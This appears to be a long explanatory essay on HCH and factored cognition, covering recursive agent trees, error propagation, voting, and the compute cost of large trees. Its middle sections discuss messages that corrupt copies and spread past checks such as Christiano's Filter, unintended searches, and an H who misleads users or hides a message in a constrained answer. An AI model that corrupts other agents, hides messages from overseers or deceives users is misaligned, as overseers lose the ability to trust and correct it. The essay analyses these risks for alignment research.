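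The 2026 paper *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes a design closer in form to weak HCH. A model working on a problem can open a separate context for a subproblem. A new instance of the same model receives only that context and can open others in turn. When it finishes, only its answer goes back to the instance that opened the context. The program keeps the unfinished contexts in a stack, just as one computer could evaluate all of weak HCH one branch at a time. The remaining difference is that a model trained on this kind of recursion takes the place of H.

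### Parallel search and step-by-step plans

Many recent systems use teams of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or running programs. Comparing a team fairly with a single agent is hard because the team usually does more computation, so a higher score may be due to the extra computation.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave teams and single agents the same budget, tools and instructions. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In others, the agents talked to one another, and in a third kind, one agent assigned the work and checked it. A fourth kind mixed these arrangements. The team with one agent in charge is the most like HCH because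 it is a tree with two levels.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where a team with one agent in charge scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. (This is a relative gain, so a score of 30 would become about 54.) Financial questions often divide into separate parts, such as looking up different figures, that one agent can combine at the end. On web browsing, where agents can follow different leads at the same time, teams whose members talked to one another gained 9.2%.

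On a planning task set in a game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each step in such a plan limits what can come next, so an agent working on one part needs to know about the other parts. The agents had to use some of their budget to keep one another informed, which left each with less for thinking. Kim and colleagues add that messages inevitably leave out some of what a single agent would remember.

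Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, whereas adding copies in HCH doesn't reduce the time each one has, so their result doesn't imply a 70% loss for HCH. More labour would fix the shortage of thinking time but wouldn't by itself prevent information from being lost in messages, because each copy would still have to read and write short summaries. Equal budgets are still the right comparison for anyone who has to pay for a tree.

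The team's structure also affected mistakes. By the paper's measure, teams of separate agents multiplied errors by about 17, compared with about four when a central agent checked the work. HCH resembles the second arrangement because every node that asks a subquestion can check the reply, although it can catch only the mistakes it is able to recognise.

Teams also became less useful as single agents improved. Once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task correctly, adding others tended to lower the score. The paper cites similar findings from other research, in which the strongest models often did better alone than weaker models did in teams. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounts for less than two-fifths of the variation in results. The statistical model was more successful at identifying the best arrangement, and did so in 87%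 of the cases set aside for testing.

The finding makes HCH harder to use as a guide to building AI. If stronger models gain less from working together on tasks researchers can measure, a tree might look unnecessary just when models start to work on questions nobody can check. These experiments can't show whether the tree would still help with those questions. A model could do well on ordinary tasks by itself and still need many copies to deal with something as large as economic policy.

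A larger team also uses more tokens in total, even when each member uses fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents used while developing applications. Use per agent fell at first and was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as more agents joined. Beyond eight, use per agent rose too, which the paper attributes to the work of coordinating. The paper measured efficiency, so its result doesn't mean that eight agents would produce the best application. The result also comes from agents working together on a shared project, whereas copies in weak HCH never have to talk to their neighbours.

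### When nobody supplies the decomposition

All of the most successful trees had some help with the decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every message, Ought's experts built the arguments, and a list of entries is easy to divide. Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing separately whether a decomposition exists and whether the worker can find it, which are two of the claims within factored cognition.

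They tested GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, on a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, so the answer to one part may be needed for the next. They ran the model alone, then as a recursive system with two levels, and finally as the same system with hints about how to divide the problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Subject | Alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
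|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

On average, the recursive system did better than the model alone, but it did much worse in two subjects. Without hints, it solved only about a fifth as many mathematics problems as the model alone, and about a quarter as many computer science problems. With hints, it did better than the model alone in both subjects. It mapped how the parts of each problem depended on one another and sent each part to a separate call. The same model could therefore follow a workable way of dividing these problems, but it often failed to find one without help.

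The gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret because the recursive system could write and run programs, which are very good at chess and logic puzzles. The comparison didn't include a version that could run code but had nobody to consult, so some or even most of the improvement may have come from running code rather than dividing the work. In mathematics and computer science, where the hints helped most, the final scores were only about six points above those of the model alone.

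Zhang and colleagues also looked at where recursive runs on the list-labelling task went wrong. The first attempt at dividing the problem strongly affected the final score, although the system often recovered from a bad start. Showing the system an example of a good division improved both its first attempt and its results, even when the example came from an unrelated task. This suggests that some of the skill of dividing problems carries over between tasks. HCH needs such a general skill because H's instructions can't include a plan for every question.

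A model may also be able to learn this skill. The same team took Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and trained it on 1,000 recorded runs in which a larger model had divided up other kinds of tasks. Its scores on the long-document tests rose by a median of 28%, and it made fewer mistakes and finished more than three times as fast. But the small model was copying a larger one that could already divide work reasonably well, and in HCH nobody above H's level could provide such examples.

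Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a system that finds its own way to divide a task. Some of its agents propose ways to split the task into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this until the tasks are small enough to answer directly. It is much more like HCH than their chain for the Towers of Hanoi. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but schools teach a standard way of breaking up a long multiplication, so the agents had a familiar method to rediscover. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small steps, or for which finding the steps would take too much computation.

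## How errors and manipulation spread through the tree

Even if H divides a question well, some copies will make mistakes, and a few may do harm. Such failures are bound to happen somewhere in a large tree, so it matters a lot how far each one spreads.

### A tree made of people

The main reason to trust HCH is that people do all of its reasoning. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger describes this in terms of optimisation, meaning any process that searches for whatever scores highest by some standard. A powerful search with the wrong standard can do a lot of damage. He argues that if designers control what the people in HCH do, all the optimisation should come from those people, and none from ideas competing to spread among them. Elsewhere he has added the condition that designers can instruct H not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs.

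One reader replied that human society is also a group of people, and it often does things that no intelligent member would choose. Copies of H wouldn't have the conflicting interests that societies are full of, but *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example that doesn't need any conflict. Someone wants YouTube to earn more money, so one group of agents proposes getting more views. Another group, which doesn't know why more views are wanted, raises the number by counting every view three times.

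Long chains of delegation have a similar problem. If each copy preserved 99% of what the copy above it cared about, only about 37% would be left after 100 layers. Zhu accepts in the FAQ that some distortion of this kind happens by default. Christiano proposes aiming for copies that are corrigible, meaning that they try to help, keep the person they work for in control, and are extremely cautious about whether they are succeeding. A corrigible copy would ask if it didn't understand the purpose of a task, but in weak HCH asking would use up its turn.

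Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is a fairly simple idea and that anyone who has enough of it will want more. According to the FAQ, he agrees that he could be wrong about this, and that if he is, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole approach.

### How honest mistakes add up

Suppose a tree has N nodes, each gives a wrong answer with probability ε, and a single wrong answer anywhere spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the final answer is right is

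(1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ e^(−εN)

so ε can't be much larger than 1/N. The tree with ten levels and ten questions per copy has 1,111,111,111 nodes. If each copy makes a mistake once in a billion days, the tree has only a 33% chance of getting everything right. For a 99% chance, each copy could make only one mistake in about 110 billion days.

Fortunately, not every mistake spoils the result. A copy may notice that a reply makes no sense, or the reply may not affect its conclusion. Let f be the fraction of wrong replies that make the answer above them wrong too. A mistake k levels below the top has to get past k copies, and there are bᵏ nodes at that level, so the expected number of mistakes that reach the top is

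ε × (1 + bf + (bf)² + … + (bf)ᴸ⁻¹)

The table applies this to the ten-level tree. The last column gives the error rate at which the expected number is 0.01.

| Wrong replies that spoil the answer above (f) | Sum in brackets | Tolerable error rate per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1,023 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 1,111,111,111 | 1 in 110 billion |

Extra levels do little harm when f is below 1/b, because mistakes die out faster than the tree grows, but above that threshold every extra level makes the result less reliable. Someone who asks ten questions must therefore catch at least nine out of ten wrong replies or reach the right answer despite them. This may be realistic for arithmetic, but HCH is meant for questions whose answers H often can't check.

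Caching makes some mistakes more serious. If many copies reuse a saved answer and it is wrong, they all receive the same mistake.

### Voting

Christiano proposes making copies more dependable through reliability amplification, which combines several answerers that are usually right into one that is right more often. The simplest way is to ask the same question several times and take a majority vote. The FAQ uses the example of agents that are right 80% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time with nine agents and about 0.04% of the time with 25.

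Voting helps even more when mistakes are rare. If each copy errs with probability ε, a majority of three is wrong with probability about 3ε². If each copy errs once in a million days, a majority of three is wrong about three times in a trillion, and the ten-level tree has a 0.3% chance of containing a wrong vote.

All of this depends on the mistakes being independent. If H has a 20% chance of error on every question, a majority vote of nine copies reduces the error rate to 2%. But if his 20% average comes from always getting the same fifth of questions wrong, his copies would agree on the same wrong answers, and the error rate would stay at 20% however many of them voted. Voting makes errors more likely on questions that H usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time. The million-step experiment worked because the model rarely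 repeated the same mistake, but copies of one person have the same education and the same blind spots. A committee of different people in the role of H would share fewer blind spots, but every copy of the committee would still have those.

Many questions also have no single right answer to vote for. For these, Christiano suggested that three copies discuss the question and each propose an answer. Each copy then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. This helps if well-meaning copies are at least slightly better than chance at recognising good proposals. If they aren't, voting may achieve nothing. For example, if each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which are good, the chance of a bad answer stays at 1%.

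Christiano also noted that the discussion takes time the copies could have spent on the question, and that the voters need roughly equal abilities. Two honest people may not be able to outvote a dishonest third who is much more intelligent, because the third can persuade them. In the ideal HCH all the copies are equally able, but unequal ability could become a problem when models replace them.

### The price of repetition

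The obvious way to add voting is to put every subquestion to three copies, each of which does the same with its own subquestions. This multiplies the number of nodes by three at the second level, nine at the third, and 19,683 at the tenth. The ten-level tree grows from 1.1 billion nodes to about 20 trillion. In general, repeating whole subtrees k times multiplies the total number of nodes by about k for every level below the top.

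Settling each subquestion once and sharing the result takes far fewer copies. One copy chooses the subquestions, then three copies read the same replies and vote on the answer. Their answer goes to the three copies working on the question above. Each position in the tree then needs only three copies, for a total of about 3.3 billion.

The three voters are less independent, however, because a wrong reply or a badly chosen set of subquestions misleads all of them. Copies could also vote on which subquestions to ask, which would add work at each position but wouldn't multiply it from level to level.

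### Messages that take over their readers

Voting can also protect against rare bad behaviour. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that once in a million days he might feel "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". About 1,100 copies in the ten-level tree would feel this urge, but two of the three copies at the same position would almost never both feel it.

A clever argument for sabotage is different, because if it persuades one copy it may persuade them all, so consulting more copies may not help. Christiano uses the term "attack" for any series of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, suggests that an attack might be a misleading philosophical argument or a form of blackmail. It might also be a text that exploits a quirk of the human mind, as certain altered images fool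 image-recognition systems. An attack could arrive in the original question, or a copy that had gone wrong by chance could write one.

A corrupted copy can then try to corrupt others. Since H reads each reply before he writes his next question, he can pass text from one branch to the next. Ordinary mistakes may be easy to catch, but an attack works by convincing its reader, so f could be close to 1. In the worst case, one successful attack anywhere in the tree would reach the top.

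An attack may arise without anyone designing it. Copies constantly write texts, and readers will be more likely to repeat some than others. Over many rounds of copying and rewording, the texts that readers tend to repeat become more common, whether or not they are true or useful. This is the competition among ideas that Hubinger hoped to keep out of HCH. Shah, summarising Christiano's *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that such selection among 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the evolution that produced human beings. A successful text might look ordinary, such as a warning so important that every reader feels obliged to pass it on. The argument is speculative, and it is much weaker for a small tree where copies mostly exchange short answers about separate topics.

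Christiano's post proposes using the tree to check itself. Before a reply passes up the tree, a procedure called Filter has copies find the best argument that something in the record of how the reply was produced is harmful, and then judge whether the record should count as harmful given that argument. Filter runs this check three times and takes a majority vote. If the majority finds a problem, the copy that asked receives a special symbol instead of the reply. The copies that do the checking use the same filtered tree, so Filter also checks their work.

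Suppose a computation turns malicious with probability ε, and a check takes k times as much work and therefore turns malicious with probability kε. An attack gets through only if at least two of the three checks fail, which happens with probability roughly (kε)². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, this is about one in ten billion. Voting is easier here than in Christiano's discussion among three copies, because "Is there a problem?" is a yes-or-no question.

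But this calculation again treats failures as random. If a particular text reliably corrupts its readers, it may corrupt all three checkers. Shah thought the hope was that only a small part of the computation would be malicious, so that a tree too small to contain the attack could still detect it. He said he didn't really understand this part of the proposal and would have liked a concrete example of malicious optimisation arising among people who were each secure. Without one, it's hard to judge how serious the danger is or whether the remedy would work.

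### Searches that nobody intended

Copies can also cause harm without being persuaded of anything. In Christiano's example from *Universality and security amplification*, H asks, "What does the user want?" and one copy returns a description of the user's values. H then asks which action is best according to those values. Each question seems innocent, but together they lead the tree to search for the action that scores highest on a description that is probably wrong in places. The copies doing the search have no reason to stop and ask the user.

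Searching for whatever H would approve of has the same problem. Suppose that among a billion plans, ten are excellent and a thousand only look excellent to H. If he searches them all and picks at random from those that look excellent, he will pick a fake about 99% of the time. Without the search, he might never have come across one of these fakes.

Hubinger's condition that H doesn't run arbitrary programs is meant to prevent this sort of thing, but copies can't easily follow it when each sees only one step. As Yudkowsky pointed out, copies who run a program without understanding it can't make sure it serves good ends. The copies above them would have to recognise the danger before dividing the work.

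Christiano admitted that H would need to be sensible and also understand which kinds of optimisation make a system stop cooperating with its users. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he was mainly counting on progress in the theory. This considerably weakens the original case for HCH, because good intentions and ordinary instructions are no longer enough.

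### Questions too simple to be dangerous

Christiano's main idea for dealing with attacks is security amplification, which means combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. If a dangerous argument has to be fairly complicated, the group may be able to process it in pieces that are too simple to harm any copy. He suggested doing this with meta-execution, a scheme in which copies examine a task through pointers.

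To measure how simple a question is, Christiano imagines making up questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that he comes up with Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of complexity makes a question half as likely. Half the time, he makes up a question by thinking of a larger one and picking one of its subquestions, so a subquestion that belongs to many larger questions counts as simple. For example, "When did this event happen?" might be part of asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

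If every question has N subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than the original as long as nobody could guess the original from it with probability above 1/(2N). With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1 in 32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40 bits, and copies can keep splitting questions until every piece is below 30 bits. A 40-bit attack on the group will fail because no copy reads all of it, so a successful attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Training could turn the group into a new answerer, a group of those answerers would be even harder to attack, and so on. This also requires a group of cooperative copies to stay cooperative, which unintended searches put in doubt. Christiano says his measure of complexity can't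 be the right one, but he expects someone to find a better one.

He feels fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) contains no attack on a careful and well-briefed person. He feels unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits), and doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. At 30 seconds per question, 400 people working full-time could test all 10⁸ questions in about a year, but 10³⁰ is far too many to test.

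Some attacks may be hard to break into smaller pieces. If H finds a bad argument convincing, someone still has to judge whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and the same weakness can recur there. Christiano later noted that meta-execution can't provide security by itself, although he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

### What short messages cost

Saunders calls this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight, because each copy may read only messages from a limited set. In high-bandwidth oversight, a copy has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows.

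| What a copy may read | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limit has to cover everything a copy reads, including the replies to its subquestions. A limit on each message wouldn't be enough, because a short message that fails to persuade the copy can still make it curious enough to ask a follow-up question, and the next reply can continue the argument.

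Under such a limit, designers could in principle replace H with a table that lists his response to every permitted message. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth copies of H could.

Security amplification would make the tree worse at tasks such as translation, because copies would have to translate a sentence that none of them could read in full. After enough rounds, they might know no French at all and could only suggest using a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. He hopes the tree could still learn to use outside help, such as human translators, but consulting them would bring back some of the risk.

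Christiano is more confident about images. He tried a game in which two players argue over what a picture shows and the judge may look at only one pixel. A player who says it is a cat points to the ears, then to the lines that form an ear, until the two players disagree about a single pixel. After three rounds, he thought the honest player could win quite easily. Copies could build a description in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and even if this works, the copies wouldn't be recognising the cat the way a person does.

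Low-bandwidth oversight affects the argument that HCH is safe because it reasons like a person. Saunders writes that people would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning for the AI to learn, instead of the AI learning to reason from them. A person who reads a whole summary can use common sense that he could never write down, but a copy who sees only ten words can't. The designers would therefore have to plan in advance even for difficult philosophical questions.

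*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* raises a more basic problem, that a person's sense of what it means to be helpful may be like a translator's feel for language, which the translator can't divide into steps. If so, breaking up the work to protect the copies' willingness to help could destroy their understanding of what helping means.

Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it relied on short messages. He warns against crediting it with both the naturalness of high-bandwidth oversight and the security that low-bandwidth oversight aims for. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in a summary published by MIRI, an AI alignment research institute. He felt that Christiano's replies often answered one objection while making another worse, and he couldn't see a version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. So far, short messages seem to be an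 example of this problem. High-bandwidth oversight could still be useful for a limited time on limited tasks, as Saunders suggests, while researchers look for something more secure.

### When H would rather mislead

If every reply is accurate and no attack gets in, HCH does what H would do with an enormous amount of help. That may not be what his users asked for, as with the altruistic H who writes down a cancer treatment instead of an answer. An H who shares his users' values might also lie to them, hide a fact he thinks they would misuse, or manipulate them for what he believes is their own good.

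Choosing an honest person doesn't fully solve this. Someone who would never deceive a colleague in ordinary life might do it if he had the knowledge of a billion copies and thought millions of lives depended on it. His values could be the same, but he would have reasons and opportunities he never had before, so his ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what he would do in the tree.

Designers who trust HCH because it does what H would do could tell him to answer the question whatever happens, but they would then need it to behave differently in exactly the cases where he feels most strongly. Limiting the form of his answers wouldn't change what he wants, and he might try to hide his own message in whatever he was allowed to write.

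A more modest plan is to use HCH only as a research assistant on narrow technical questions, where H has no reason to do anything except answer. This seems reasonable for most questions, but less so if the assistant is supposed to help design a more powerful AI, because H may realise that his answer will affect the whole world. Voting wouldn't help then, since every copy, including those that check the work, would have the same reason to mislead.

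## How much compute a tree would need

Votes and filters add copies to a tree that is already enormous. The ideal HCH has unlimited copies that take no compute to run, but anyone who ran a finite tree would need compute for every node. The total depends on the number of nodes and how much compute each one's thinking takes.

### Counting the nodes

If each node asks b questions, the tree has one node at the top, b on the second level, b² on the third, and bᴸ⁻¹ on the lowest of its L levels. The total is

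N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᴸ⁻¹

Multiplying this by b gives the same sum without the 1 at the start and with an extra bᴸ at the end. Subtracting N from bN therefore leaves bᴸ − 1, so

N = (bᴸ − 1) / (b − 1)

If each node works for a time t, the total work is N × t. The formula for N doesn't apply when b is 1, but in that case the tree is a chain, so N equals L.

| Questions per node (b) | 4 levels | 6 levels | 8 levels | 10 levels |
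|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 63 | 255 | 1,023 |
| 3 | 40 | 364 | 3,280 | 29,524 |
| 5 | 156 | 3,906 | 97,656 | 2,441,406 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 111,111 | 11,111,111 | 1,111,111,111 |
| 100 | 1,010,101 | 10 billion | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |

In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it proposed a ten-level tree with ten questions per node and a day for each copy. This tree would take 1.11 billion person-days, or about 3 million person-years. Copies on the bottom level account for a billion of those days, or 90% of the total.

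Giving each copy less time doesn't reduce the total time much if the copies ask more questions. If each copy has 15 minutes and asks 100 subquestions, as in Ought's example, a tree with four levels would take about 250,000 hours, or 126 years of full-time work for one person.

### Work and waiting

Many copies can work at once, so three million years of work can take less than three million years. How long the user waits depends on how the copies ask their questions.

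Suppose each copy sends all ten questions in one batch and writes its answer when all the replies have arrived. A copy on the bottom level takes a day. The copy above it takes two days, because it splits a day of work between the time before it sends the questions and the time after the replies arrive, and waits a day in between. Each further level adds one day, so the total wait is L × t, or ten days for ten levels.

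If each copy instead reads one reply before asking the next question, it has to wait for ten subtrees in turn. Writing W(L) for the wait with L levels,

W(L) = t + b × W(L − 1)

The solution is W(L) = N × t, which equals the total work. Only one copy in the tree works at a time, so the user waits 3 million years.

Most people would want something in between, such as five questions followed by five more that depend on the replies. With r batches per copy, r replaces b in the formula for the wait:

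W(L) = t × (rᴸ − 1) / (r − 1)

| Batches per copy | Wait if each copy takes a day | Wait if each copy takes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 2.8 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 81 years | 20 days |
| 10 | 3 million years | 2,100 years |

So even one round of follow-up questions extends the wait for the final answer from ten days to nearly three years, although the total work is the same and a frozen H wouldn't notice the delay.

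The short waits also require a lot of hardware. With one batch per copy, a billion copies have to work on the same day. If only a million could run at a time, the work would take at least 1,111 days.

### Copies of a person

To convert person-days into computation, we need to know how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The second starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the physical limits on efficient computing to set an upper bound. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly,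 uses the amount of communication within the brain.

He relies mostly on models of the brain's mechanisms, which suggest that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He stresses that these calculations are rough and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

The ten-level tree contains 1,111,111,111 days of thought, or 9.6 × 10¹³ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a single answer would take about 10²⁹ FLOP.

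Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million. One answer from the tree would take about 190 times as much compute. The table applies the same price per FLOP to the tree's compute.

| FLOP per second for each copy | FLOP for one answer | Compared with training Grok 4 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
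| 10¹³ | 9.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 times | $940 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁸ | 192 times | $94 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 9.6 × 10³⁰ | 19,200 times | $9.4 trillion |
| 10²¹ | 9.6 × 10³⁴ | 192 million times | $94 quadrillion |

These figures are for copies that think for 24 hours. Limiting each copy to an eight-hour working day would reduce them by two-thirds, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute a brain requires.

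Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which is widely used for AI. That works out to about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, so a copy running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need nearly two chips. Running the whole tree would take a million chips more than five years. Getting the answer in ten days would require about 1.8 billion chips on the day the bottom level runs.

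The comparison with Grok 4 is approximate, because Epoch AI based its estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI lists no training run larger than Grok 4's among its key findings. It gives a smaller figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, but marks that figure as speculative.

Since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If this continued, a training run 192 times as large as Grok 4's would come a little over three years after Grok 4's, around the end of 2028. So 10²⁹ FLOP isn't an absurd target for an AI company. But a company trains a model once and then uses it to answer a vast number of questions, whereas the tree would use all that compute to answer a single question.

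A more basic problem is that there is no copy of H to run. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour at some level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. According to the report, no method can yet simultaneously record every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. No one knows which biological details a faithful emulation would need, either. The Allen Institute, which contributed to the work, thinks an emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away.

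Carlsmith estimates the compute needed to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. But HCH requires copies of a particular person, including their mistakes and values, and this could take much more compute than performing equally well by some other method.

The main constraint may be memory and the speed of the connections between chips, rather than floating-point operations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these are now the chief hardware limits for simulating a mammal's brain. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

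### A language model at every node

Anyone can look up what existing language models cost, but a tree of them isn't HCH, because no model answers exactly as H would. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on someone's diary. It might write convincingly in that person's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

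Suppose each node writes 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words including its working, and the model costs $20 per million output tokens. Each node then costs 20 cents, ignoring the cost of what it reads. A tree with six levels and ten questions per node would cost about $22,000, and one with ten levels would cost about $222 million.

Actual prices vary a lot around $20. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives mid-2026 list prices of $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model OpenAI released eleven weeks later.

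| Model price per million output tokens | One node | 4 levels | 6 levels | 8 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (round figure) | $0.20 | $222 | $22,222 | $2.2 million | $222 million |
| $30 (GPT-5.5) | $0.30 | $333 | $33,333 | $3.3 million | $333 million |
| $6 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.06 | $67 | $6,667 | $667,000 | $67 million |

The cheaper model, Luna, wasn't much worse. It scored higher on nine of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models, and on seven of ten tests of professional and agentic work. Its most striking weakness was recalling details from long texts, where it scored 41.3% to the other model's 81.5%. This should matter less in a tree whose nodes exchange short messages, though a node still has to read ten replies.

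An operator could also use different models on different levels. If GPT-5.5 ran the top nine levels and Luna ran the bottom one, the ten-level tree would cost about $93 million, compared with $333 million if GPT-5.5 ran every level. The saving is large because nearly all the nodes are on the bottom level.

Ignoring the cost of input is reasonable if each node asks its questions in one batch. At GPT-5.5's input price of $5 per million tokens, reading 10,000 tokens adds five cents to the 30 cents for writing. Asking one question at a time takes longer and also costs more, because the node has to reread its notes after each reply. Reading an average of 10,000 tokens on each of ten turns would add 50 cents, more than the 30 cents for output, unless the provider discounted text the model had just read.

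The weakest assumption is that 10,000 tokens can replace a day of H's work. A finding from Redwood Research allows a rough check. On tasks so long that a model completes them only half the time, the model costs about 3% as much as a person doing the same work. If a day's task is about that long and a day of H's time costs $400, each node would cost $12. A six-level tree would cost $1.3 million and a ten-level tree about $13 billion. Half of the nodes would also fail, which is far above the error rates a large tree could tolerate, and voting would at least triple the price.

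### What cheaper tokens buy

Adding a level multiplies the number of nodes by about b. If the price of a node falls by a factor of F, the same money therefore buys

log F / log b

more levels. With ten questions per node, a tenfold fall buys one more level. A hundredfold fall buys two, and the difference between GPT-5.5 and Luna is worth about 0.7 of a level. With two questions per node a tenfold fall buys more than three levels, and with a hundred questions it buys half of one.

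So how soon trees will get deeper depends on how fast prices are falling, and estimates of that vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching a past model's score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

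Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline, by a factor of five to ten a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. This matters because many newer models cost less per token but use far more tokens to reason before they answer. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the decline at a factor of 13 a year.

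The lowest figure is from *The Price of Intelligence* by Louis Zhu (2026), not the Zhu who wrote the FAQ about Christiano's research. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, based on public benchmarks, and found that the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Time until one more level costs the same (b = 10) |
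|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13 times | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | 12 to 17 months |
| Louis Zhu | 1.7 times | 4.5 years |

Given Louis Zhu's margin of error, the last figure could be anywhere from about two and a half to 21 years. His index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025 when important new models appeared, so extra levels may become affordable in jumps.

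The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI track the cheapest models that reach a given standard, while Louis Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Someone running a billion nodes would presumably switch to the cheapest model that could do the work, so the faster price declines estimated by Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI seem more relevant to a tree. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than those studies suggest.

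A node has to deliver a completed task, and he couldn't establish that the cost of one had fallen after allowing for quality. But his data included only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in the study behind the 13-fold estimate, and he says he can't use the data to test that study's result.

Simple work may also be getting cheaper more slowly than difficult work. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. HCH is meant to turn hard questions into easy ones, so the price of running most of its nodes might fall at the slower rate. Each added level would then again take more than four years.

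Prices may have started falling again since Louis Zhu's data ended. Fortune (2026) reported in September that sellers were starting to price tokens more like a commodity. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, saw a growing divide between the frontier AI that a few technology-heavy companies can afford and the everyday AI that other businesses use. A tree could cut its costs by using everyday models for its bottom level.

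### Better models that cost more

All of these estimates hold capability constant. The trend would reverse if every node used the best available model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models was rising by three to 18 times a year. If it rose tenfold a year, the same money would buy one fewer level each year.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that over seven years in which AI agents learned to handle much longer tasks, the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI replied that the cost of using the newest models can be significant in the short run but shouldn't last, because the price of any given capability falls quickly. Redwood Research says that models cost more per task because they are doing longer tasks, and that their cost relative to human labour hasn't risen.

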